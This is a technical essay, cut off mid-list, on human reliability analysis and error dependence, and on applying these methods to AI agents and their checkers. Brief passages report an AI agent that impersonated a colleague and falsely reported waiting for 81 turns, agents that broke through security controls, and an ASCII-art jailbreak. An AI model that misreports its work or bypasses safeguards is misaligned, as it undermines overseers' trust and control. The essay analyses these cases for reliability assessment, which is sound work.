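Experiments that could settle whether the effects of two conditions add or multiply need many trials. If the conditions separately raise an error rate from 2% to 4% and 6%, adding predicts 8% for both together and multiplying predicts 12%. Telling these predictions apart reliably takes about 400 trials under the combined conditions, even if the other three rates are known exactly. If all the rates were ten times lower, and so closer to those in a control room, it would take about 4,400 trials.

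Researchers therefore tend to study tasks that people often get wrong, and this may make the effects of combined conditions look additive even if they are not. Suppose two conditions each raise the error rate in a laboratory from 20% to 40% by multiplying the odds of an error. Together they would produce errors in 64% of trials, which is close to the 60% predicted by adding the two increases and far from the 80% predicted by doubling the rate twice. A researcher would reasonably conclude that the effects add. But for an operator with a normal error rate of 0.1%, the same two conditions would raise the rate to 0.71%, while IDHEAS-ECA, with a weight of 2 for each condition, would predict 0.3%.

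### Replacing SPAR-H

The NRC has accepted IDHEAS-ECA for regulatory use and, according to its 2023 slides, has applied it in its program for finding plant events that came close to an accident. The change from SPAR-H has been gradual. Hunter and colleagues wrote that the NRC was "exploring the transition", and in late 2024 Chang wrote that IDHEAS-ECA "will be the primary tool" for such work.

NRC analysts have since reanalyzed several of the most important HFEs in the SPAR models, along with others that involve portable equipment, and checked how the new HEPs would change the estimated frequency of core damage. They also worked through two hypothetical events to see whether the new HEPs could lead to different regulatory decisions. Smith (2025), in *Research Information Letter (RIL) 2024-17*, calls the results "a good start" on a library of examples for later analysts.

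Chang reports that the group also found problems. Analysts were unsure when they could leave out understanding and decisionmaking, much the same question that two teams got wrong at Halden. They could not confidently choose among the ten levels of severity that some PSFs have. The short descriptions of three similar entries, all about missing or poor checks by colleagues, did not make clear which one applied. The NRC is writing a desk guide to make analysts more consistent, and guidance on time, recovery and the uncertainty of an HEP was also unfinished in 2024. The NRC has a separate method, IDHEAS-DEP, for links between HFEs.

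The NRC released IDHEAS-DATA in January 2025 and *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* (2025) in July. The verification compares the data and the staff's classifications with the original sources. This check can catch a misread study, but it cannot show that a rate measured in one field holds in another.

Kim, Hong and Kim's *Understanding Methodological Differences in Human Reliability Analysis* (2026) applied IDHEAS-ECA and the standard Korean method to 34 human failure events at French-designed plants. IDHEAS-ECA generally gave lower human error probabilities. The paper suggests this is because IDHEAS-ECA considers several failure modes for each task, but adding a failure mode can only raise the total, so the method's low minimum values seem a likelier cause. The comparison had no data from crews, so it cannot show which method is more accurate.

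The Halden and American studies provide a design for a test that could show this, but none of the evaluations of IDHEAS-ECA described here used it. The general method's list of subjects for further research includes validating how it calculates HEPs.

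## Linked errors and recovery (1983 to 2026)

IDHEAS-ECA, like most earlier methods, estimates the probability of one HFE at a time. A plant has so much backup equipment that a serious accident usually takes several failures, so a risk model has to combine the HEPs of all the crew failures involved. Suppose an accident requires a fault that occurs once in ten years, followed by three crew failures with an HEP of 0.01 each. Multiplying gives 0.1 × 0.01³ per year, or once in ten million years.

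That multiplication is correct only if the errors are independent. A crew that has misread the situation will probably act on the same misreading at the next step. If each failure raised the HEP of the next action to 0.15, the accident would happen about once in 44,000 years. The software that solves risk models can hide this problem because it discards combinations of failures that look negligible. Analysts therefore give every HFE an artificially high HEP while they search for combinations, and then study how the errors in the remaining combinations are linked.

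### THERP's five levels

The 1983 THERP handbook provides five levels of dependence. In the table, N is the HEP of the second action on its own. The last two columns assume both actions have an HEP of 0.001.

| Dependence | HEP of the second action after the first fails | Value when N = 0.001 | Probability of both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.051 | 0.000051 |
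| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.144 | 0.00014 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.50 | 0.0005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |

The joint probability ranges from one in a million to one in a thousand, depending only on the level of dependence the analyst chooses. In Bell and Swain's example, a colleague's high dependence on the first operator changed an HEP of 0.02 to 0.02 × (1 + 0.02)/2 = 0.0102.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that all five formulas are versions of one:

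HEP after a failure = a + (1 − a) × N

Here a is the degree of dependence, which is 0%, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. One can read it as the chance that the second error follows automatically from the first; otherwise, the second action fails at its usual rate.

When N is small, the second action's conditional HEP depends far more on a than on N. Better training that cuts the second action's basic HEP from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the joint probability tenfold at zero dependence. At low dependence, the same training reduces the conditional HEP only from 0.060 to 0.051. Choosing "low" instead of "zero" can therefore remove most of the benefit of refining an HEP.

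### Choosing a level

SPAR-H uses the same five levels, and its analysts choose one by asking whether the two actions share a crew and a location, whether they are close in time, and whether new cues appear between them. Whaley and colleagues warn against mechanically applying the table built from these questions. THERP's levels were meant for small steps within a task, such as turning neighboring switches, where dependence is normal and the analyst has to justify independence. Whaley and colleagues consider independence normal between whole HFEs, so an analyst who assumes dependence should be able to explain it, usually by describing a wrong belief that lasts from one action to the next. Misleading gauges or a situation that resembles a well-rehearsed one can sustain such a belief.

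A crew may fail to restore the feedwater and then fail to start feed and bleed. The same people do both jobs in the same room, minutes apart. If they failed to restore the feedwater because they kept expecting a pump to restart, the same expectation could delay feed and bleed. But if they tried everything and a breaker kept tripping, they have learned that they need another way to cool the reactor, which may even prompt them to start feed and bleed.

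According to Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026), in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*, traditional methods start from the opposite assumption and treat all the HFEs in a combination as fully dependent unless the analyst justifies a lower level of dependence. A plant's model can produce tens of thousands of combinations, so this approach takes a lot of work and often gives pessimistic results.

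Many analysts also set a minimum value, or floor, for the joint HEP. The NRC's 2005 guidance recommended 0.00001 for any sequence with more than one HFE. Its authors told Whaley and colleagues that they wanted to make analysts consider dependence and had not intended a firm limit. A floor protects against links between errors that analysts missed, but it also hides improvements. Three independent errors with HEPs of 0.01 have a joint probability of 0.000001, which the floor raises tenfold to 0.00001. If the plant then halves one of the HEPs, the result stays at 0.00001.

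### Forty years without data

Yang and Park write that the handbook gave no documented basis for the five values of a and recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have used the original values ever since.

Yang and Park tried to estimate a by counting. If w people fail the first action and m of those also fail the second, then m/w estimates the second action's HEP after a failure, and solving the formula above gives

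a = (m/w − N) / (1 − N)

They applied this to students who had started up a reactor on the Compact Nuclear Simulator. For their eight example pairs of actions, a ranged from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level. But each pair had only 12 to 16 trials and one or two joint failures. One of the two values of 100% rests on a single student who failed the first action and then the second.

The estimates also depend on N. Yang and Park used SPAR-H's value of 0.001 because they assumed that links with earlier actions had already raised every error rate in the experiment. For one pair, this gave a = 53%. The students failed the second action of that pair about a third of the time overall, and using that rate for N would give a = 30%. The true value of N is probably between 0.001 and a third, so the data suggest that the links are strong but don't show how strong.

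In an analysis they call preliminary, Yang and Park also looked for conditions that predict dependence, with mixed results. Actions in the same area of the display were more closely linked, as expected. So were actions that required different kinds of thinking, possibly because a diagnosis and the response to it form one continuous task.

### Modeling the cause of the link

Another approach is to model why two errors occur together. Ekanem (2013) used a Bayesian network in *A Model-Based Human Reliability Analysis Methodology (Phoenix Method)* to connect HFEs through the conditions they share. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026) develop this further in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis* and distinguish two causal links. Two actions may share a condition, such as a confusing procedure, so that failing one is evidence about the other, or the first failure may change the conditions,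 for example by using up time or raising stress.

To illustrate a shared condition, suppose a procedure has a 5% chance of being confusing. Crews fail each of two actions 20% of the time if it is confusing and 1% of the time if it isn't.

- The HEP of either action by itself is 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0195.
- If the crew fails the first action, the probability that the procedure is confusing rises from 5% to 0.01/0.0195, or 51%.
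- The HEP of the second action is then 0.51 × 0.2 + 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.107, more than five times as high.

This corresponds to a = 9%, between THERP's low and moderate levels, and plant staff can see that rewriting the procedure would remove most of the dependence. Conversely, if the crew succeeds at the first action, the procedure is probably fine, and the second HEP falls slightly to 0.018. Cheng and colleagues studied a case in which operators open steam valves by hand after a power failure. There, the second action arises only if the first succeeds, so including dependence lowered the second action's HEP.

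A network requires someone to supply more numbers than THERP does, and it covers only the causes that the analyst includes. Cheng and Mosleh note in *Human Error Dependency Treatment in Human Reliability Analysis* (2025) that links between errors often start with shared organizational or design factors, which researchers have rarely explored.

### IDHEAS-DEP and its rival

The NRC's own replacement is IDHEAS-DEP. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021), in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, set out three steps. The analyst first checks whether both actions rely on the same faulty procedure with no chance to recover in between. If so, the second HEP is 1. Otherwise, the analyst asks whether the two actions

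- serve the same function or use the same system,
- happen close together in time,
- involve the same people,
- happen in the same place, or
- follow the same procedure.

If none of these applies, the actions are independent. If any does, the second step is to consider how the first failure might make the second action harder. It could leave the crew with a wrong picture of the plant, use up people or equipment, or change the conditions in some other way. The analyst rules out the effects that do not apply and rates the rest as low, medium or high, choosing high when there is too little information to tell. Each rating has a value d, and the values combine as follows, where P₂ is the second action's own HEP:

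HEP after a failure = 1 − (1 − P₂)(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…

The third step, which is optional, recalculates the HEP in IDHEAS-ECA with the worsened conditions.

Hunter and colleagues' HEP for feed and bleed was 0.0046, with 20 minutes available for an action that takes about 5. Suppose the crew first spends 7 minutes failing to restore the feedwater. That leaves 13 minutes, or 2.6 times what the action needs. *Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System Human Reliability Analysis* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2022) gives a d of 0.01 for that margin. The crew may also have become biased toward the wrong strategy, which has a d of 0.05. The HEP becomes 1 − 0.9954 × 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.064, 14 times as high. If the analyst decides that training rules out the bias, the HEP is 0.015. If the analyst thinks the first failure has left the crew thoroughly misunderstanding the situation,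 d is 0.3 instead of 0.05 and the HEP is 0.31.

The NRC says the method does not use THERP's five levels. With a single effect, however, its formula is algebraically the same as THERP's, with d in place of a. The improvement is that each d value comes from the conditions in IDHEAS-ECA and has a stated reason. The d values therefore inherit IDHEAS-ECA's uncertainty about error rates from other fields, and analysts can still disagree about the reasons. The guidance first appeared in 2021. In a November 2025 notice, *Research Information Letter Report*, the NRC invited public comment on it until January 26, 2026.

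EPRI finished a different method in 2025. Thornsbury and colleagues explain that analysts group actions that one misunderstanding could defeat together and write a short account of that misunderstanding. They then add it to the fault tree as a single event that fails the whole group, much as engineers model common-cause failures of pumps. If the actions' probabilities of cognitive failure lie within a factor of ten of one another, the group's event gets the lowest of them. The actions cannot all fail together more often than the most reliable one fails, so this amounts to assuming complete dependence for cognitive errors within a group. Between groups, the method assumes independence, apart from one extra event that acts as the floor. The results therefore depend on the grouping. Peer reviewers found no fundamental flaws in April 2026 but asked for a better documented basis for the grouping.

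### Credit for recovery

Recovery has the same problem. The supervisor in the backup-pump example would miss 10% of the crew's errors if independent, but misses (1 + 0.1)/2 = 55% at high dependence, which raises the HEP from 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 to 0.02 × 0.55 = 0.011.

Analysts give more credit when something new enters the situation, such as an alarm or a different team. Thornsbury and colleagues report a general practice of multiplying by 0.1 for the arrival of the emergency response team or extra crew, but only when more than an hour is available. Kichline and colleagues treat a successful, related action between two errors as breaking the link between them, but unlike the Bayesian networks, they do not lower the next HEP after a success.

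Adding checkers helps less than one might hope. SPAR-H treats a third error in a chain of checks as at least moderately dependent on the earlier ones, and a fourth as at least highly dependent. Whaley and colleagues found analysts applying this rule to any third human failure event in an accident. They limit the rule to checkers who look over the operator's shoulder, especially those who know and trust the operator and don't fill in their own form.

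### Twenty steps and a checker

The formulas apply to an AI agent as easily as to a crew, but the values of a were guesses about people and shouldn't be expected to fit a language model. The following numbers are illustrative. If an agent's task has 20 steps, it gets each one wrong 1% of the time, and any uncorrected error ruins the result, the task fails with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. Now suppose the agent has a checker that would miss 10% of errors if it were independent of the agent.

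| Dependence between agent and checker | Errors the checker misses | Tasks that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10% | 2.0% |
| Low | 14.5% | 2.9% |
| Moderate | 23% | 4.5% |
| High | 55% | 10% |
| Complete | 100% | 18% |

If the checker is highly dependent on the agent, adding a second checker that is equally dependent on the first reduces failures from 10% to 5.9%. With a single independent checker, failures would be 2.0%.

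When the agent and the checker are the same model, their errors are likely to be dependent, because they have the same training and often work from the same material, like two colleagues reading the same faulty gauge. Pan and colleagues cite experiments that support this, in which agents built on one model tended to fail together.

Unlike THERP's authors, an analyst can measure how strongly two models' errors are linked. Suppose each model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong. If their errors were independent, they would share about 10. If they share 40, Yang and Park's formula gives a = (0.4 − 0.1)/0.9 = 33%, between moderate and high dependence. The analyst should also record whether the wrong answers match, because two different wrong answers at least reveal that there is an error. The questions should resemble the agent's real work, since two models may agree on easy tests and disagree on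 hard ones, or the reverse.

### How errors spread in long runs

The calculation above assumes the 20 steps are independent, but agents' records show that they are not. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The first error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through a run, and the failure became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, the record contained information contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it.

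One record they describe resembles a case of the persistent wrong belief that Whaley and colleagues look for in crews. An agent had to use a company chat to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some software. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

In 31% of the runs, an agent or a tool flagged that something had gone wrong, but no response removed the error. Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so their sample excludes any run in which an agent caught its mistake and finished the task. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how often agents recover. A language model labeled the runs one at a time. In 37 of the 88 runs that people had labeled earlier, it placed the origin of the failure before the step that people had marked as decisive. Both labels could be right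 if the model and the people were looking for different things, but the difference leaves some doubt about the timing.

The study is more useful for deciding what kind of recovery to credit. Returning the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agents would have followed again, so an analyst should treat a retry as highly dependent on the first attempt. Wang and colleagues found it more promising to have separate judges read the neglected evidence and to check the agents' beliefs against the outside world.

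Some shared failures are unrelated to reasoning. In 26 of 58 runs in one collection, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. The filter could also stop a checker that relied on the same provider.

Links between steps have one effect in the other direction. If errors cluster in a few runs, fewer than 18% of runs contain any error, but those runs contain several, which may all look consistent with one another to a checker.

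### Are human and AI errors independent?

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* estimates that a laboratory researcher and an AI together miss 6% of hazards by multiplying the researcher's miss rate of 20% by the AI's 30%. For a tired researcher who misses half of hazards, the same calculation gives 15%. The paper argues that an AI used as an adviser makes errors "largely uncorrelated" with lapses of human attention, but it does not measure the correlation.

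By THERP's formulas, the pair misses 8% of hazards at moderate dependence and 13% at high dependence. Both rates are lower than the researcher's 20%, so an AI that isn't independent can still help, though less than an independent one would.

Some hazards are harder for everyone to see, so the researcher and the AI can miss the same ones even though fatigue and tunnel vision seem unlikely to affect both. Suppose half the hazards are obvious, and the researcher misses 5% of them and the AI 10%. The other half are obscure, and the researcher misses 35% and the AI 50%. The averages are still 20% and 30%. Even if the two work independently on each hazard, both miss 0.5 × (0.05 × 0.10) + 0.5 × (0.35 × 0.50) = 9% of hazards, which is 1.5 times the paper's estimate.

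The paper also cites medical studies in which AI support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, or to 55% of the original rate. If doctors always accepted the AI's corrections, this result could come from an independent AI that misses 55% of errors or from a highly dependent one that would miss only 9% on its own. To tell these apart, researchers would need the AI's error rate on the same patients without the doctors.

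All these calculations assume that the researcher looks as carefully with the AI as without it. The paper calls uncritical deference to wrong AI output the most dangerous case, and studies of people who oversee AI examine how often this happens. If the errors are independent, the researcher's miss rate could rise from 20% to 67% before the pair did worse than the researcher working alone. At high dependence, it could rise only to 31%.

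## Hardware, software or human: models for learned components (1990s to 2026)

A risk model needs a failure probability for an AI component, just as it does for a pump or a crew. Analysts already have ways to estimate this probability for hardware, software and people, each based on a different idea of why failures happen. The right idea for a learned component depends on what kind of component it is, and modeling a language-model agent requires drawing on all three.

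### Hardware: a rate over time

For hardware, analysts estimate a failure rate. If λ is the average number of failures per year, the probability that a part fails within t years is

1 − exp(−λt)

A pump that fails once in ten years has a λ of 0.1 per year, so its chance of failing in a given month is 0.0083. The formula assumes a constant rate. Wear raises the rate, so plants replace parts before they get old.

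A second pump helps less if both pumps can fail for the same reason. Suppose each fails to start 5 times in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail 25 times in a million. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables both, such as the wrong lubricant, both fail about 520 times in a million. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and THERP uses the same arithmetic for two linked human errors.

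### Software: faults that wait for an input

A program has no parts that wear. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper from 1993, point out that its faults are there from the start, and that it gives either a right or a wrong answer to each input. The uncertainty lies in which inputs will arrive. Software engineers describe these with an operational profile, the mix and frequency of situations a component meets in use. The probability of failure on one demand is then

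P(failure) = Σ P(input) × (1 if the program fails on that input, 0 if it does not)

Suppose a program fails whenever two alarms arrive at the same instant, and this happens in 1 of 10,000 demands at one plant and 1 of 100 at another. The same program is then a hundred times more likely to fail on a given demand at the second plant.

The number of faults is therefore a poor measure of reliability. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

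### How little testing can show

Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testing to demonstrate this would take about ten billion hours, which is 1.14 million years on one computer or 114 years on 10,000. Even if bugs were fixed during testing, they estimated by extrapolating the improvement of six experimental programs that finding the last bug that must be fixed to reach this failure rate would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

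In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a perfect test record is worth. For an observer with no earlier knowledge of the program, the probability that it runs for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

t₀ / (t + t₀)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. To conclude after only 1,000 hours of testing that it has a 50% chance of a million failure-free hours, an observer must be almost that confident before the test begins.

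Littlewood and Strigini found the other grounds for such a belief weak. If a development method has succeeded on all ten past projects, the same kind of reasoning gives the next project a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. Engineers can test a beam under far more load than it will carry in service, but they can't do the same with software, because it fails on particular combinations of events. A repair can also introduce a new fault, which weakens the evidence from earlier tests.

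Several teams can write separate versions of a program and combine the versions' outputs by voting. Butler and Finelli describe the best-known test of this idea, in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini attribute part of this to inputs that are hard for every version.

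These limits apply to extreme requirements and to programs that handle several inputs a second. If a system gets one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time Butler and Finelli calculated falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. They set this case aside because flight control does not work that way, but an AI component that a plant consults only in emergencies might receive inputs that rarely. IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronics, still recommends statistical testing at the strictest level. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

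### People: a probability for each context

A human error probability (HEP) is defined for a task under stated conditions, and ATHEANA sums the probabilities of unsafe actions over contexts much as the software formula sums failures over inputs. In the software formula, the input determines whether the program fails, whereas ATHEANA still assigns a probability to an unsafe action once the context is given.

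| Component | Chance of failure in a given situation | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Much the same each time, rising with wear | Records of many similar parts |
| Software | Either 0 or 1 | How often the triggering inputs occur |
| Person or crew | Anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on conditions | A nominal HEP, adjusted for conditions |

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can succeed and then fail on the same request. In that respect a language model belongs in the last row, even though it is a program.

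### Two methods that crossed the line

Risk analysts applied ideas from HRA to ordinary software before anyone proposed HRA for AI. In *Context in the Risk Assessment of Digital Systems* (1999), Chris Garrett and George Apostolakis argued that software fails when it meets a context its designers had not prepared for, rather than at random, and they borrowed ATHEANA's term "error-forcing context". They combined event trees and fault trees with a model of how a program and the equipment it controls affect each other over time, to search for the sets of conditions that lead to failure.

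The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 was a failure of this kind. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4 and could not handle the new rocket's greater horizontal speed. The backup computer ran the same code and shut down for the same reason. The term "error-forcing context" suits software better than people because the context does force the error, so the analyst needs only the probability of the context.

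The Idaho National Laboratory's BAHAMAS method uses HRA in another way, to estimate how many faults a program contains from the errors its developers are likely to make. Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, explain the calculation. It covers six stages of development, from concept to maintenance. For each task in a stage, the analyst takes an HEP from THERP, with medians of 0.003 for leaving something out, 0.003 for doing something wrong, and 0.0001 for misunderstanding the problem. The sum is the probability that the stage introduces a defect. Reviews then reduce it:

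share of defects remaining = exp(−4 × C × R)

C is the share of recommended checks that the reviews cover, and R is the average number of reviews per task.

Suppose a stage has ten coding tasks, each with a 0.006 probability of a defect from an omission or a wrong action. The probability of a defect in the stage is then 10 × 0.006 = 0.06. In the historical records behind the method, about 53% of the defects that code inspections found were faulty algorithms. After one review covering half the checks, the probability that such a fault remains is 0.06 × 0.53 × 0.135 = 0.0043. Two reviews covering all the checks leave a probability of 0.00001, about 400 times lower. The result depends mostly on the review formula, and Shorthill and colleagues acknowledge that their uncertainty range does not account for the choice of formula.

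They also found no HRA method designed for software work, so they assume that engineers defining a project make errors the way a control room crew does when diagnosing an abnormal event. They treat every remaining defect as certain to cause a failure, which ignores the operational profile. IBM's 5,000-year faults suggest that this could greatly overstate the defects' effect.

BAHAMAS would be harder to apply to a trained model, because many of a model's faults don't start as human errors. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear, a rule no developer wrote. HRA could still help with the human work in training, such as labeling images, where an analyst can count both the errors and the opportunities for error.

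### Three AI components and a crew

The table compares a control room crew with a tank's water-level controller, an image classifier and a language-model agent. We assume the controller and the classifier stop learning before deployment.

| Question | Tank controller | Image classifier | Language-model agent | Crew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it vary on identical input? | No | No | Usually | Yes |
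| Do copies fail together? | Always | Always, on the same image | Often | Crews share training but are not copies |
| Does an update change it? | Only retraining | Only retraining | A new model, prompt, tool or document can | Training changes people gradually |
| Can analysts test it thousands of times? | Yes, cheaply | Yes, with labeled images | Yes, but runs are long and hard to judge | No |
| Does it explain or conceal its errors? | Neither | Gives a confidence score, which may be high for a wrong answer | Gives an account, which may be false | Can usually explain, but may not know the cause |

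Bye would treat deterministic algorithms, but not language models, largely as ordinary software. Bye's example is a learned controller for a tank in the chemical industry, which did a task that a conventional controller could not. It worked perfectly after training. If engineers limit such a controller's inputs and outputs, Bye argues, they can use confinement and testing to find out what might go wrong and how likely it is. Backup safety systems handle the consequences, so the plant's safety does not have to depend on the AI.

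The example supports confinement more than determinism. If a controller has three inputs with 100 possible readings each and keeps no memory, an engineer can try all million combinations in 28 hours at a tenth of a second each. An image classifier is just as deterministic, but there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible black-and-white pictures of 100 by 100 pixels. Engineers can test only a sample and have to assume that the classifier treats similar images alike, which is often false. When someone alters images deliberately to mislead a classifier, the best accuracy on a standard benchmark is not much above 70%, according to the National Academies. A classifier's errors also depend on where it is used, so one trained at a university hospital may do worse at a hospital for veterans, although nothing inside it has changed.

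A language model would not be safe to treat as a tank controller even if it were deterministic. An engineer can remove most of the randomness by making the model always choose the most likely next word, but a user who rephrases a request may still get a different answer. Zhao suggests separating how often each kind of request occurs from how often the model fails across the ways users might word it. A test that asks each question once, in one standard form, measures neither.

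### Running the same task twice

Analysts can measure how far an agent behaves like software and how far it behaves like a part that fails at random. Suppose an agent fails 10% of tasks. If every task has the same 10% chance of failing on each attempt, two attempts both fail on 1% of tasks. If the agent always fails on the same tenth of tasks, both attempts fail on 10%, and retrying never helps. Running each task twice shows where the agent lies between these extremes. Agents built on the same model tend to fail on the same tasks, so few analysts should expect a result near 1%.

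Whether failures are random or depend on the task also determines how much a large test can show. Suppose an analyst runs 100 tasks 30 times each and sees no failures. If failures are random, all 3,000 results count, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.001. If failures depend on the task, the repeats add almost no information and the bound is about 0.03.

To support the failure rate of one in a million that Bye mentions for nuclear process control, an analyst would need about 3 million runs without a failure on varied, realistic tasks. A controller that takes a tenth of a second per run could finish them in three and a half days. An agent that takes ten minutes per task would need 57 years, or three weeks with 1,000 copies running in parallel. The computing is therefore feasible, but collecting 3 million realistic tasks and judging the results correctly is much harder, since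 one wrong verdict per million would equal the failure rate being tested.

Such a record also goes out of date. Pan and colleagues want engineers to document every change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow and to retest the parts it affects, because the old evidence may no longer hold. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the consultancy Adelard for the UK nuclear regulator, addresses systems that keep learning while in use. Engineers would have to show that every possible change in such a system's behavior was safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases.

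The analyst also cannot rely on the agent's own account of its reasoning. Pan and colleagues warn that a model can produce a fluent explanation after the fact, or reach a correct answer through an invalid argument. They count the latter as a failure of reasoning. That rule is sensible if the reasoning will be used to authorize a later action, but it requires someone to check every step.

### Reliability for a particular user

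*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats a language model as software and applies the operational profile directly. Its method, HIP-LLM, estimates the probability that a model will complete the next n tasks without failing. That probability is sⁿ, where s is the success rate for one user's mix of tasks.

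In tests of four older models on coding and reading questions, GPT-4o correctly answered 90.9% of yes-or-no questions about short passages and 55.2% of multiple-choice questions for high school students. If nine tenths of a user's questions are yes-or-no and the rest are multiple-choice, the model answers 87% correctly and has a 26% chance of getting ten in a row right. If the proportions are reversed, the figures are 59% and 0.5%.

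HIP-LLM groups related tasks, so results on one type of coding task change the estimates for other types of coding task but not for reading. It also replaces the single prior of ordinary Bayesian updating with a range of priors and reports the resulting range of estimates. Suppose a model fails 3 of 10 tasks, and the analyst's earlier evidence is equivalent to one to three failures and one to three successes. The estimated failure rate then lies between 0.29 and 0.43. With 300 failures in 1,000 tasks, the choice of prior hardly matters, and the estimate lies between 0.300 and 0.302.

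That narrow range covers the analyst's doubts about the prior, but not mistakes in the task mix or the scoring. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues had no records of real use, so they based their mixes on the sizes of the test sets, and they assume that the scoring is correct. They also assume that every task starts in a fresh session, and acknowledge that an agent with memory breaks this assumption and needs a different model. Analysts of nuclear protection systems partly address a similar problem by counting a whole sequence of linked sensor readings as one demand. An analyst can likewise count an agent's whole task as one trial. This accounts for links between steps, but not for what the agent carries over to the next task.

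Zhao proposes writing the claim down before testing. For a customer service assistant, the claim might be that, with 95% confidence, fewer than 2.5% of billing disputes end in a serious failure for a given version and group of customers. If the conversations are independent and representative, 119 in a row without a serious failure would be enough to support it. Testing can readily support a claim this modest, but not the aviation requirement.

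### Using more than one model

Mishra and colleagues propose combining hardware measures, such as the average time between failures, with HRA and resilience engineering, the study of how systems cope with trouble and recover. They applied their framework to status records from services such as OpenAI's. A failure rate over time suits outages well because servers and networks break down and get repaired, but a service can run normally and still give wrong answers.

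The models can therefore cover different failures of the same component. If an agent's service is down 0.5% of the time, and the agent gets 2% of tasks wrong when the service is up, the agent fails 1 − 0.995 × 0.98 ≈ 2.5% of tasks. Outages and mistakes need different remedies. A second agent from another provider protects against an outage at the first provider. A second copy of the same agent does not protect against that outage or against mistakes that both copies share.

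HRA still applies wherever people remain involved. Bye thinks most modern HRA methods can still analyze the operator's part, because they start from what the person has to do. He doubts that automation built with AI creates kinds of failure for the operator that other automation doesn't.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders raise a difficulty for using HRA on the AI itself. HRA's multipliers depend on errors clustering under conditions that an analyst can name in advance. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge, several at once, more when tired, and often while admitting that they are unsure. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) argues that language models err at seemingly random points, without clustering by topic, and sound just as confident when they are wrong.

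Copies of a language model often fail on the same tasks, so at least some of their errors cluster, though not where a person would expect. If the errors were random in every sense, a constant rate like a pump's would be the right model, and running a task several times and taking a vote would remove most of them. Schneier and Sanders recommend asking a model the same question repeatedly in different words, but this is likely to remove fewer errors when they cluster.

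Schneier and Sanders also give examples of human-like behavior. Models are sensitive to wording, as people are in opinion polls, and some lose track of the middle of a long document. Pretending to be someone else can trick both people and models. But researchers have got past a model's safeguards by spelling out dangerous requests in pictures made of typed characters, a trick that would not fool a person.

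Greater ability will not necessarily make AI errors easier to predict from human ones. Surfing Complexity's *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, a blog post on reliability engineering, argues that more advanced agents will behave in more complex ways without becoming more human-like. It discusses agents that broke through security controls to reach their goals, which a manager would not think to list among a colleague's likely errors. Researchers have to identify the conditions that matter for AI by testing AI, and they have measured some of them since 2024.

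## How conditions change AI failure rates (2024 to 2026)

The weights in IDHEAS-ECA are ratios of error rates. These ratios are hard to measure for a control room crew, because the crew remembers an accident it has already faced. A researcher can give an AI model the same task as often as needed, change one condition and count the failures. If the resulting ratios were stable, an analyst could use them the way SPAR-H uses its multipliers.

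Measuring a condition's effect requires repeated runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 agent tasks under identical conditions. Scores varied on 18% of the tasks for OpenAI's GPT-Sol and on 46% for Anthropic's Sonnet. The average score hardly changed because tasks that got worse offset tasks that got better. Someone who ran each task once with a condition and once without it would see many results change and might wrongly blame the condition.

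### Conditions measured one at a time

**Tool faults and stray messages.** Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, took 618 tasks in a simulated set of nine apps, such as changing a password or sending money. They gave each task to 16 models in a clean version, in versions with one added hazard, and in a version with every hazard that fitted, usually four. This came to 202,290 runs. The hazards were:

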